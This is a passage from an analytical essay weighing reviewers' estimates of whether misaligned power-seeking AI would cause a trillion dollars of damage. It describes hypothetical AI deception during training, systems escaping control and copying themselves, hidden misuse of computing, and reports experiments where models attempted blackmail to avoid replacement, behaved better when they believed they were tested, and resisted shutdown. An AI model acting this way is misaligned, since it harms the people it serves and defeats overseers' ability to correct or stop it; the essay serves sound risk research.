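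Lifland could answer that a safeguard has to cover the least careful actors. Suppose that 45 of the fifty deployments have a 1% risk each and the other five have a 21% risk each. The average is still 3%, and the chance of at least one failure is about 80%. Making the 45 careful deployments perfectly safe would lower that chance only to 69%, because the five careless ones account for most of it. Carlsmith also mentions the winner's curse, the tendency of auctions to be won by the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value. Similarly, the first developer to release a risky system may well be the one that most underestimated the danger.

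The case for 80% or more is strongest if APS systems spread to dozens of developers and some of those developers aren't covered by any shared system of control. The argument from numbers is much weaker if only three or four companies can build such systems and one authority can inspect all of them.

### How long the systems have before 2070

More years also mean more deployments, and the reviewers disagree greatly about how many years there will be. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Kokotajlo put the chance of APS systems by 2030 at 50%, against about 20% for Carlsmith. Kokotajlo puts the chance of their arrival by 2070 at 77%, so about two thirds of the futures in which they arrive by then leave at least forty years for something to go wrong. On Carlsmith's estimates, the share is less than a third.

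The 2070 deadline explains little of the gap between Kokotajlo's 90% and Carlsmith's 65%. Suppose that the remaining arrivals are spread evenly up to 2070, and that systems arriving in the last five years have only a 20% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage in time. Even if every earlier arrival led to such damage, the deadline would take about seven points off Carlsmith's estimate and three or four off Kokotajlo's, leaving about twenty points of the gap unexplained.

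As Carlsmith summarises them, Kokotajlo's reasons are mostly about how people will respond. He thinks much of the optimism about AI depends on useful early warnings, which could fail to come in many ways, and that civilisation would probably respond inadequately even if they came. He also argues that people should defer at least a little to the pessimists. A forecaster who starts at 65% and gives a third of the weight to people who say 95% would move to 75%. But the forecaster would also have to give some weight to Anonymous 1 and the superforecasters, who would pull the estimate down again, so deference alone doesn't favour a high number.

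The deadline is harder to square with Wallace's answer of 95%, because he gives APS systems only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070. If their possible arrival dates were spread evenly from 2021 to 2070, about a tenth would fall in the last five years, and on the same assumptions as above his answer couldn't exceed 92%. Someone that doubtful would probably put more weight on the later dates, which would lower the limit further. Either he expects enormous damage within a very few years of the first systems, or he largely ignored the deadline when he answered 95%.

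### Power that people give away or misuse

Levinstein wanted the report to pay more attention to the possibility that people will voluntarily give AI systems power. This possibility could weaken one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubt, that the systems may not be capable enough to do great damage. A system that a bank has put in charge of its loans doesn't need to be good at hacking to get access to the money. Carlsmith himself notes that a misaligned system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. If people delegate enough to them, systems with fairly modest abilities could do a trillion dollars of damage.

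Some of that damage wouldn't count towards the fourth premise, though. If a company gives a system control of its factories and the system runs them badly, the losses count only if the system misled the managers to get control or fights to keep it. So a forecaster who expects people to hand over a great deal of control should expect larger losses from AI, but shouldn't count all of them in this estimate.

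Levinstein's other comments tend towards optimism. He wanted more discussion of the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and of advantages humans might have besides intelligence. He also observed that humans aren't especially power-seeking. The first two comments help explain why he gives only even odds that such damage would grow into complete disempowerment, but none of the three explains his 80% on the fourth premise.

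Anonymous 2, the computer scientist, complained that Carlsmith's framing neglects the link between catastrophes caused by people misusing AI and those caused by misaligned AI. If a criminal directs a system to rob banks and it does exactly that, the fourth premise doesn't cover the losses. But the same criminal may remove a system's safety restrictions, give it hacking tools and then lose control of it. People who misuse AI would therefore add to the number of careless deployments, and they have little reason to join a shared safety scheme. Misuse could also lower the risk, since Anonymous 2 suggests that it may provide early warnings and prompt people to correct the problem.

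It's unclear how much of the "over 80%" comes from this. After a large loss, investigators might be unable to tell whether a system had obeyed a malicious user or pursued its own objective, and a forecaster who counted every such case would more easily reach a high number. Anonymous 2 gave the fifth premise a probability far below 1%, which is consistent with expecting frequent and costly abuse that never comes close to ending human control.

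## The case for 65% or less

The other six reviewers gave the fourth premise between 10% and 65%, and the superforecaster panel gave it 25%. A low answer to this premise doesn't always come with a low estimate of the chance of a takeover. If the first three premises hold, Nanda, at 63%, thinks a takeover is more likely than Carlsmith does, and Anonymous 1, who gave the lowest answer of all, thinks it is much more likely than the superforecasters do. The table divides futures where the first three premises hold into three outcomes. The two columns on the right come from multiplying each person's answers to the fourth and fifth premises. The panel's row uses medians, so it is approximate.

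| Reviewer | Less than $1 trillion of damage | More than $1 trillion, without complete disempowerment | Complete disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| Nanda | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Tarsney | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Thorstad | 70% | 30% | 0.15% |
| Superforecaster panel | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 35% | 39% | 26% |

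Anonymous 1 and Carlsmith are 55 percentage points apart on the fourth premise, and 38 of those points concern disasters that stop short of complete disempowerment. Anonymous 1 gives such disasters very little probability. On that reviewer's numbers, people nearly always catch a problem while it's small, and if they don't, they nearly always lose control for good. The panel, by contrast, expects a fair number of very costly failures and almost no takeovers.

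Tarsney's 40% comes with little explanation. In summarizing his review, Carlsmith says only that Tarsney is somewhat more hopeful about avoiding high-impact failures. But Tarsney is less hopeful than Carlsmith about alignment, giving the third premise 50%. Given feasible APS systems and strong incentives, his answers imply a 20% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by this route, close to Carlsmith's 26%. Tarsney may be counting some safeguards at the fourth premise that Carlsmith had already counted at the third.

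His optimism could apply to any part of the premise. The other reviewers' reasons are easier to match to specific parts. Some are reasons to doubt that people would deploy the misaligned systems, some to doubt that deployed systems would seek power on a serious scale, and some to doubt that they could do a trillion dollars of damage.

### Whether people would deploy the systems

Carlsmith expects competition to push developers into risks they would otherwise refuse, but Aschenbrenner thinks societies are usually far too cautious about new technology. His best examples come from the Covid-19 pandemic. American regulators suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a more contagious variant was spreading. In 2020, no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He thinks such trials could have brought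 vaccination forward by six months or more, which would have given a country that ran them a huge advantage over its rivals.

These are good examples because competition could easily have overcome caution but didn't. Carlsmith accepted that they help, but he pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, as a case that went the other way. Vaccines also need a regulator's approval before anyone can sell them, so they stay off the market if officials do nothing, whereas a company can release most software unless officials step in. Risky AI systems might therefore be deployed even if people are as nervous about AI as they were about vaccines.

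Aschenbrenner lowers only his estimate for the fifth premise because of this argument, but a reader who finds the argument convincing also has a reason to put the fourth premise below 65%.

Nanda thought Carlsmith had paid too much attention to what a rational developer would gain or lose by releasing a system, and too little to biases. A team that has spent years on a system may find reasons to trust it, for example, and staff who have doubts may assume that somebody else has checked. If such biases are common, they could lead developers to make even a trillion-dollar mistake, so the size of the potential loss is less reassuring. Biases can also make people too timid, as in Aschenbrenner's examples, so Nanda's point doesn't by itself favour a higher or a lower number.

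He also wanted warning shots to appear in the argument as a separate variable. If *w* is the chance of a clear warning, the probability of the fourth premise is

P(damage) = *w* × P(damage | warning) + (1 − *w*) × P(damage | no warning).

Two people can reach Nanda's 63% with very different beliefs about warnings. One might think a warning is 58% likely, and that great damage is 40% likely after a warning and 95% likely without one. The other might think a warning is 90% likely, and that great damage is 60% likely after a warning and 90% likely without one. A clear warning would lower the first forecaster's estimate to 40%, but the second's only to 60%. Their answers to the fourth premise as Carlsmith worded it would not reveal this difference.

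Anonymous 1 argues that climate change, one of Carlsmith's examples of how self-interested actors can harm everybody, is a misleading comparison for AI deployment. Almost anyone can emit carbon, but few actors will be able to build APS systems. If only half a dozen companies and governments can build them, they can negotiate with one another, and inspectors can visit all of them, which they can't do with every driver and farmer in the world.

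Still, some actors deploy systems they didn't build. Similarly, a fairly small number of companies extract most of the world's oil, but their customers burn it. In a reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith notes that most of the computing power goes into training a system, so a finished one can pose a serious threat without a large share of the world's computers. By the same reasoning, somebody who steals or downloads a copy could deploy a system they could never have built.

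Anonymous 1's argument is stronger if customers can use the systems only through the builders' own computers, because an AI company could then cut off any customer immediately, whereas an oil company can't switch off a customer's car. But the argument supports an answer as low as 10% only if that arrangement lasts until 2070, or at least until safe systems become easier to build.

### Subtle misalignment and serious misalignment

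Aschenbrenner accepted 65% because damage on the scale of climate change seemed quite plausible to him. He pointed out that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI. This suggests that great harm doesn't require superhuman ability, which weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubt. But terrorists set out to cause harm, and Aschenbrenner doesn't expect deployed AI systems to be anything like terrorists. He thinks developers will solve the more basic alignment problems because their products would be useless otherwise, and that the misaligned systems they do deploy will be only "subtly misaligned".

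Aschenbrenner's example is a system that maximises GDP. It understands what GDP is, so it doesn't do things like hacking the statistics, but it neglects opera because it ignores the intrinsic value of culture. He thinks human society already behaves roughly like this, and that such a system might even do better. He contrasts it with a system that behaves well through all its testing and many years of use, while people give it more and more control, and then reveals that it was deceiving them. He finds this second case implausible, partly because the system would need extremely advanced long-range planning and, in most versions of the story, many other systems would have to keep up the same deception.

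If most misalignment is as mild as the opera example, 65% looks too high. Suppose nine tenths of the futures in which the third premise holds contain only subtle misalignment, and the remaining tenth are certain to bring a trillion dollars of damage. To reach 65% overall, the subtle cases would have to do that much damage 61% of the time. But a system that maximised GDP and neglected opera would do little damage by most monetary measures, and neglecting opera isn't power-seeking.

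Aschenbrenner could answer that small harms add up, as carbon emissions do. If ten million AI agents each took $2,500 worth of computing time a year beyond what their tasks needed, and hid this from the people who would stop them, the waste would total $25 billion a year, or a trillion dollars over forty years. No single case would alarm anyone. The combined harm would meet the wording of the fourth premise, but it would be a chronic expense rather than the kind of catastrophe most readers picture.

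Carlsmith replied that much of what worries him lies between subtle flaws and decades-long deception, which he doesn't see as the main kinds of misalignment to consider. A system might hack its way out of its owner's control, copy itself onto the internet, and quietly earn money and improve its abilities. Another might talk a company into doing its bidding. Neither would have to fool the whole world for twenty years. Carlsmith thinks people may well fail to correct such cases, which would then add to the world's many other problems.

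He expects a lot of deception if misalignment is common, but he doesn't assume that the systems coordinate it or plan it from the start. Many systems could be misaligned at once because nobody had worked out how to build aligned ones. Some systems, like the clever chimpanzees in his report, might gain power without deceiving anyone.

Carlsmith also doubts that the GDP system would be harmless. GDP and human welfare are correlated in today's economy, but he expects that a powerful system pursuing only GDP would end that correlation. A flaw can look small while a system has little power and become serious once it has more. Developers would then remove the flaws they can see at small scale but let through some that only look subtle.

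Thorstad makes a similar distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but argues that a system would need a far worse defect to threaten humanity, and he describes two candidates. In "catastrophic underweighting", a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than they are. In "rapid swamping", it values some goal so strongly that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the harm of disempowering people. He thinks the known examples of flawed goals in AI are far milder than either.

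The green tea example is less safe than it looks, because even a slight flaw can lead to swamping. Suppose the system gives each cup of tea an excess value *e* and gives human disempowerment a disvalue *D*. If every cup adds the same excess value, the tea outweighs the disempowerment once the number of cups exceeds *D*/*e*. Halving *e* only doubles the number of cups required, and a system with enough power might be able to produce them. But if each further cup is worth less than the one before, the total may never reach *D*, in which case the flaw stays harmless no matter how powerful the system becomes.

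So whether misalignment is subtle depends both on how far a system's values differ from human values at the start and on what those values lead to at large scale. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith assumes that the results are usually bad, while Aschenbrenner assumes that they usually aren't. Neither gives direct evidence. The question matters somewhat less for the fourth premise than for the fifth, since a system can do a trillion dollars of damage while still caring a good deal about human beings.

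### Whether the systems could do enough damage

Anonymous 1 suggests that developers may need better control over an AI system's decisions before they can make it more capable. An assistant that strays from its instructions can't finish a long project, so a developer who can't correct this can't sell the assistant or use it to build the next one. On this view, capability and control rise together, so nobody gets a very powerful system they can't direct.

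This looks like an argument against the third premise, Alignment Difficulty, but Anonymous 1 thinks that premise is 80% likely. The two views are consistent if safe APS systems are hard to build and the unsafe ones stay near the bottom of the APS range, too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage. But a system can be useful even if developers control it in only some ways. They need it to do what they ask today, while they are watching, and they can't infer from this what it will do when it gets an opportunity to take more power.

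Defenders could also limit the damage. Aschenbrenner thinks long-range planning is much harder for AI than, say, human-level language use, so he expects APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AI. By then, he argues, the world will have plenty of narrow systems built for cyber-defence, which would make it harder for a misaligned system to hack into physical infrastructure. Carlsmith replied that attackers may still have the advantage, and that a system can also gain power by trading with, deceiving or threatening people.

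The two disagree most about whether planning and strategic awareness make a system better at the tasks that bring power. Carlsmith thinks it highly plausible that they do, since the ability to make sophisticated plans is an advantage in science, business and persuasion. He adds that it would be a big source of comfort if he were wrong. But a forecaster shouldn't count that possibility under both the second premise, Incentives, and the fourth. If planning systems had no advantage over narrow ones, there would be less reason to build them, and the second premise might be false. Anyone estimating the probability of the fourth premise has already assumed that the incentives are strong, so APS systems are probably better than the alternatives at something that people badly want. But they might still be no better at attacking computer networks than narrow systems are at defending them.

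None of Anonymous 1's reasons looks strong enough to bring 65% down to 10% on its own, but together they could. If the small number of builders halved the probability, limits on capability removed a third of the rest, and people's response to early failures halved what remained, the probability would be about 11%. This assumes that each safeguard works as well when the others have failed. A desperate race between two builders could make them less willing to cooperate or to stop after an early accident. If so, the three reductions would tend to fail together, and the probability would be higher.

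### Thorstad's 30%

Carlsmith's summary of Thorstad's review contains no specific reason for the 30%. Thorstad wanted the report to be clearer about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness a system needs, and to give a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. He was also sceptical of permanent disempowerment. His doubts about convergence and disempowerment fit his answers to the third premise (0.1%) and the fifth (0.5%) much better than his answer to the fourth. His 30% is far higher than either figure, which means he thinks a trillion dollars of damage is quite possible if he is wrong about alignment.

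Thorstad's later papers help to explain this pattern, though they don't give a new estimate. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) examines mathematical results that are supposed to prove that AI systems will seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also covers informal arguments. It restates Carlsmith's fourth premise without a dollar figure and treats all six premises as unconditional claims. Any probability for the restated premise would therefore have to include Thorstad's doubts about whether APS systems will exist and whether alignment is hard, which the 30% did not include.

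The 2026 paper's main target is also a stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad notes that most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. The AI equivalent of many bank robberies could do a trillion dollars of damage without any system trying to rule the world. Someone who thinks robbers are rare and would-be world rulers much rarer could reasonably give the fourth premise a probability of 30% and the fifth 0.5%.

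The paper also suggests why his doubts might weigh less at the fourth premise than at the third. He says that the leading arguments for both premises rely on instrumental convergence. If he supposes that the third premise is true, he must also suppose that useful goals that don't make power attractive are hard to find. That removes some of his grounds for doubting that systems would seek power, but not his doubts about how much they would seek.

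Thorstad's exact figure deserves little weight. In an online discussion after his review, he said he wanted to criticise the practice of stating credences, among other things, because he thinks it's often harmful.

### The superforecasters' 25%

Since the panel gave all three earlier premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, its low answer on the fourth must come from doubts about deployment, the strength of the power-seeking or the size of the damage. The panel gave the fifth premise 5%, which suggests it was very confident that people can contain a misbehaving system even after a trillion dollars of losses. It presumably also expected people to contain most systems before the losses got that large.

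The panel may also have had fairly weak systems in mind. In a separate set of questions, it gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, half its probability for APS systems. Carlsmith observed that the two answers are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure that the difference justified so large a gap. If every AGI would count as an APS system, about half of the panel's futures with APS systems have no AGI by 2070. The overall chance of a trillion dollars of damage could then reach 25% even if the chance in those futures were only 5%, but the chance in the other half would have to be 45%, close to Garfinkel's answer.

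That calculation is rough, because futures with AGI are more likely to satisfy the second and third premises, which would raise their share and lower the 45%. But the calculation shows how a doubt about scale could account for much of the difference between the panel's estimate and Carlsmith's. Readers who expect the first APS systems to be general and powerful would need to adjust the panel's 25% before adopting it.

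Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little towards the superforecasters'. The arguments he had read in their reviews hadn't changed his mind much, and he wasn't sure how far to defer to their forecasts alone on long-term questions. He had also already allowed for the many thoughtful people who think the risk is lower than he does. He was speaking mainly of the overall risk, but his reasons apply to the fourth premise too.

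Unpersuasive written arguments are a weak reason to discount the panel, as Carlsmith partly recognised. He thinks much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging this. A reviewer could list the same considerations as everyone else and weigh them better, but still write nothing that would persuade him.

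He did accept that, to be consistent, he had to lower his estimate somewhat after seeing the panel's low numbers if higher ones would have raised it. How far he should lower it depends on how surprising the numbers were, and he thinks he would have expected low ones. For example, a forecaster at 65% might see a 75% chance that the panel will come in lower, and expect to go up to 74% if it doesn't. That forecaster has to go down to 62% on seeing the low numbers, because 0.25 × 74 + 0.75 × 62 = 65. Someone who had been confident that the panel would agree with them would have to move much further.

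Carlsmith also cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters still gave much lower probabilities than specialists for several extinction risks after the two groups had discussed them. One participant objected that their subgroup had barely argued, so the tournament may be weaker evidence of how superforecasters respond to arguments than Carlsmith supposed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts that 169 participants made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. On this evidence, credentials are no reason to prefer either the superforecaster panel's 25% or the specialists' higher figures. But the test covered only about three years.

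## Whether flawed objectives lead to large-scale power-seeking

Much of the reviewers' disagreement is about instrumental convergence, the thesis that flawed objectives lead to power-seeking by default. Garfinkel found this the least convincing part of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith himself names it as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

### From a flawed objective to a trillion dollars of damage

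Carlsmith starts with an APS system whose objectives are flawed, so that it misbehaves on at least one physically possible input. Some of this misbehaviour involves planning, and the system understands the world well enough to predict what power would bring. Carlsmith argues that, in general and by default, such a system will also seek power in unintended ways on at least one possible input.

His reason is that a system with more options is more likely to have one that it rates highly. The flawed grid system, for instance, could favour its chosen town more reliably if it had extra computers and nobody could switch it off. Carlsmith uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of aims that serve almost any objective: staying in existence, keeping one's objectives unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

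He also cites a simple simulation in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. As Carlsmith notes, OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage this. The example shows that agents can learn that resources are useful, but not that they would keep taking them if training penalised it.

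The argument so far concerns only possible inputs, whereas the third premise, Alignment Difficulty, concerns the inputs a system would actually receive. Carlsmith has since accepted that instrumental convergence alone doesn't justify moving from one to the other. One also has to judge how well developers can control a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances, and he says his report deals with this more by cataloguing challenges than by arguing directly.

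The third premise concerns how hard it is to build safe systems, while the fourth concerns how much damage follows when people deploy unsafe but tempting ones. The earlier steps don't establish how often a system seeks power or how much it takes. A system that uses an hour of computing time without authorisation, even once, already counts as practically PS-misaligned. Someone could therefore accept instrumental convergence and the third premise and still give the fourth a low probability.

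How much power a system seeks depends partly on how easy it is to get. Carlsmith points out that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Suppose a system's attempt to gain power succeeds with probability *p*, and the system gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. A system that cares only about these results has reason to try when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If it would lose nine times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, it needs better than a 90% chance of success.

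A small theft is usually more likely to succeed than a takeover, and the consequences of failure may be less severe. Systems could therefore have reason to attempt small thefts long before a takeover made sense for them.

### Garfinkel's argument from feedback

Garfinkel accepts a version of instrumental convergence in which the best strategy for the vast majority of possible objectives would involve taking power in harmful ways. But he doubts that we can infer much from this about the systems developers will actually train.

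He illustrates the doubt with a toy car that can either leave its engine off or turn it on and then choose among several speeds. If the car has three choices of speed at each of five steps, there are 243 possible journeys with the engine on and only one with it off. If all the journeys were ranked at random, leaving the engine off would have a 1 in 244 chance of coming first, or 1 in 100,001 with ten speeds. But a trainer who wants the engine off can give negative feedback whenever the car turns it on, and this is no harder with ten speeds than with three. The number of objectives that favour power is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to train a system not to take it.

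Garfinkel's next example shows how a system could be misaligned without seeking power. Developers train a planning system to avoid violence and to stay away from doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They penalise anything vaguely violent, but the training environment has only one fire exit. The system learns to avoid all violence, but only that particular door. In a new building it walks through fire exits but still harms nobody.

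Carlsmith had acknowledged in his report that such systems are possible, but he thought building one might be a "delicate dance", because the system would have to keep passing over plans that it could see would work. Garfinkel replied that the system needn't ignore those plans, because it can consider them and rate them badly, as most people do with murder. Carlsmith found the example useful. He suggested that rules about how to act may be less closely connected with power-seeking than goals about what to achieve, and said his report could have been clearer about this.

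A real system would have far more opportunities for harm than a toy car, and its trainers couldn't penalise every one in advance. Garfinkel considers this problem, noting that a system that has met only green exit signs may walk through a door with a red one. But he thinks it would take an extremely large failure of this kind for a system trained with consistent penalties for coercion to set out to conquer the world. Only a tiny share of possible behaviours would conquer the world, so random errors in training are unlikely to produce one. Something would have to push training strongly towards such behaviour, and he sees no obvious reason to expect that.

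Human judges can also reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Carlsmith describes, people trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, but it learned to move so that it only appeared to grasp it. Garfinkel doubts that errors like this would accumulate into conquest. There are many intermediate behaviours between those of a harmless personal assistant and a competent conqueror, including clumsy attempts at conquest and smaller acts of violence or manipulation. Feedback would turn one into the other only if people kept rewarding worse and worse behaviour over a long period.

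Human history doesn't worry him much either, because evolution often rewarded violence. He says that, on high-end estimates of violent death in the past, the average person who passed on their genes may have committed about a quarter of a murder. Training would almost never reward an AI system for murder, and could regularly reward it for letting people switch it off.

Garfinkel ends by saying it's an open question whether a useful AI system that won't kill everyone is more like a plane that doesn't crash or a pair of trousers that doesn't explode. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. It's easy to make trousers that explode by putting gunpowder in the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers produces explosions by accident.

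### Good behaviour for bad reasons

Carlsmith replied that he worries much less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding behaviour that looks good but comes from bad motives. Suppose developers train a system to do science, and early in training it acquires the objective of learning as much science as possible, even if that harms people. Later it becomes able to work out that it will be corrected if it misbehaves during training and deployed if it behaves well. From then on it does what the trainers want, so their rewards leave the flawed objective in place, and the system never makes the clumsy attempts at conquest that Garfinkel expects people to notice.

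This answers the argument about intermediate behaviour, but only if the system acquires a flawed objective before it learns to hide it, the incentives favour waiting, and the developers miss the deception. Carlsmith admits that this is "a pretty specific kind of story" and says he would feel a lot better if he knew that such deception would never happen.

Garfinkel had recognized part of the difficulty himself. He imagined a Bond villain who has to learn world domination by trial and error, as people learn to ride a bicycle. Somebody would stop the villain early on. But a system that plans can make its mistakes inside a simulation, and if people can't read the simulation, they may see only the finished plan. He therefore had some sympathy for the view that planning adds substantially to the risk, though he was unsure how much.

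The two also used "planning" differently. Garfinkel meant a way of improving a system's behaviour through simulation instead of experience, while Carlsmith meant something a trained system does when it decides how to act. In Carlsmith's sense, a system could learn to plan through ordinary trial and error and then plan something that no trainer had rewarded.

Garfinkel also objected to describing AI systems in terms of objectives at all. He argued that a person who spends most of the day at home playing video games makes plans and understands the world, yet is no threat to anybody. Describing AI systems by their objectives makes building one like that seem like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and hoping it stays still. Carlsmith answered that even this person would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that the hard part is building a system that is just as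 unthreatening but far better than people at science, hacking and persuasion. He conceded that some excellent scientists are much like couch potatoes in other respects, so it isn't hard to imagine making a system better at science without making it more inclined to seek power.

Penalties can also fail without deception. A system that has learned not to kill people might freeze them instead, if that serves its purpose and nobody thought to penalise it. Developers also cannot penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because they want their systems to learn useful things and to keep running. Even so, the chance that such penalties work is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for optimism.

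Garfinkel's argument matters most for the third premise, to which he gave a probability of only 15%. He gave the fourth 50%, which suggests that he didn't give the argument as much weight there.

His argument also gives more reason to doubt that an AI would try to conquer the world than to doubt that it would cause a trillion dollars of damage. Conquest is very unlike anything a personal assistant does, while moving money without permission or misleading a customer is much closer to ordinary office work, and a smaller failure of training could produce it.

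### Thorstad's demand for a positive argument

In his review, Thorstad asked for more positive reasons to believe in instrumental convergence. In his 2026 paper, he separates three claims that he thinks people conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that these agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity if they succeeded.

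Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. We therefore can't infer that an agent will pursue something useful without a further argument about what else the agent values. In the formula above, such scruples would add to the cost of trying, even when success is certain.

Even a complete refutation of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would leave Carlsmith's fourth premise open, since that premise requires much less.

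Thorstad then looks at the evidence that training gives systems the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad finds such examples too mild and objects that many involve very simple systems. He argues that a system that has learned from a vast range of human writing is much less likely to make such mistakes.

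He tried this on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Carlsmith's 2021 report already addresses this. He expects advanced systems to understand what people want, since that makes them more capable, but thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. A fraudster, for example, may understand honesty without being honest. GPT-4o's reply shows that it could recognise a monstrous plan when somebody described one, but the reply is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with real tools and a real opportunity.

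In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) discusses experiments in which language models expressed a willingness to seek power. She points out that the models might not act on what they said, and that they may have been repeating things from their training text. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's refusal, so it is only weak evidence that models wouldn't seek power.

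Philosophers still disagree on the matter. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still hold that instrumental convergence gives reason to expect AI systems to seek power and self-preservation, and they call the record of existing alignment techniques uninspiring. Goldstein also co-wrote the work that Thorstad cites on the moral understanding of language models, so one can apparently accept that point without accepting Thorstad's conclusion.

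Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in a simplified model of decision-making, it is best to keep many options open under most ways of assigning rewards. Thorstad argues in his 2024 paper that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. Garfinkel's toy car example suggests a separate problem with inferring the probability that a trained system will seek power from a theorem about most possible rewards. The inference works only if training is about equally likely to produce any of those rewards, and developers choose rewards so that it is not.

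### What experiments have found

In 2023, Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but knew of no public example of an AI system engaging in misaligned power-seeking. Researchers have since tested many language models in situations where the models would benefit from gaining influence or avoiding replacement. In 2026, AI companies reported real incidents.

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, tested sixteen models from several developers. In their best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a control version, with no threat of replacement and no conflict between the company's goals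 and the model's, no model resorted to blackmail.

These developers had trained their models to avoid harmful conduct, so the result is evidence against the hope that such general training reliably carries over to unfamiliar situations. But the researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately closed off most of the harmless options. They had also put compromising information where the model would find it, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

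Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. This fits Carlsmith's worry that systems may behave better when they think people are watching. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't assign its beliefs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

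Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite instructions not to. In some versions of the test, a model did so in up to 97% of runs. The rate varied considerably with the wording and position of the instruction to allow the shutdown.

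Nanda, one of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, examined an earlier version of this test with Rajamanoharan, a colleague at Google DeepMind. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) argues that the models faced two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't always end it.

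If a model resists shutdown only because it has misjudged which instruction matters more, it may have misunderstood its instructions, and its behavior wouldn't clearly count as misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. But people often give unclear instructions, and a powerful system that treats every unfinished task as a reason to keep running could still do a lot of harm, even if it has no wish to survive.

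Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a broader criticism by comparing research on AI scheming with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human traits into what they saw. They ask for clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. The blackmail study had a control condition, which supports the view that the threat and the conflict of goals caused the behaviour, but the study doesn't show how often models meet such threats outside a laboratory.

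### Why frequency says little about scale

To get from a test result to a yearly cost, one needs several other numbers. Let *N* be the number of tasks that AI systems carry out in a year, *q* the share of tasks that offer the kind of opportunity in the test, *f* the rate at which systems misbehave when they get one, and *d* the average damage each time. The expected damage is

*N* × *q* × *f* × *d*.

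The experiments estimate only *f*, and only for particular models in particular scenarios. Suppose that AI systems carry out a hundred billion tasks a year and that *f* is 96%. If one task in a billion offers the opportunity, there will be 96 cases a year. A trillion dollars of damage over forty years is $25 billion a year, so each case would have to cause about $260 million in damage. If one task in a million offers the opportunity, there will be 96,000 cases a year, and each would have to cause only about $260,000. With the same *f*, the damage required per case differs by a factor of a thousand.

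The average can also mislead, because if nearly all the damage comes from a few very large failures, a thousand small tests could miss them. The size of those failures depends on how much access people give the systems and how long an attempt goes on before somebody stops it. Blackmailing one fictional executive doesn't prove that a model could keep control of a bank, hold off the people trying to remove it, or do the same in a thousand companies at once.

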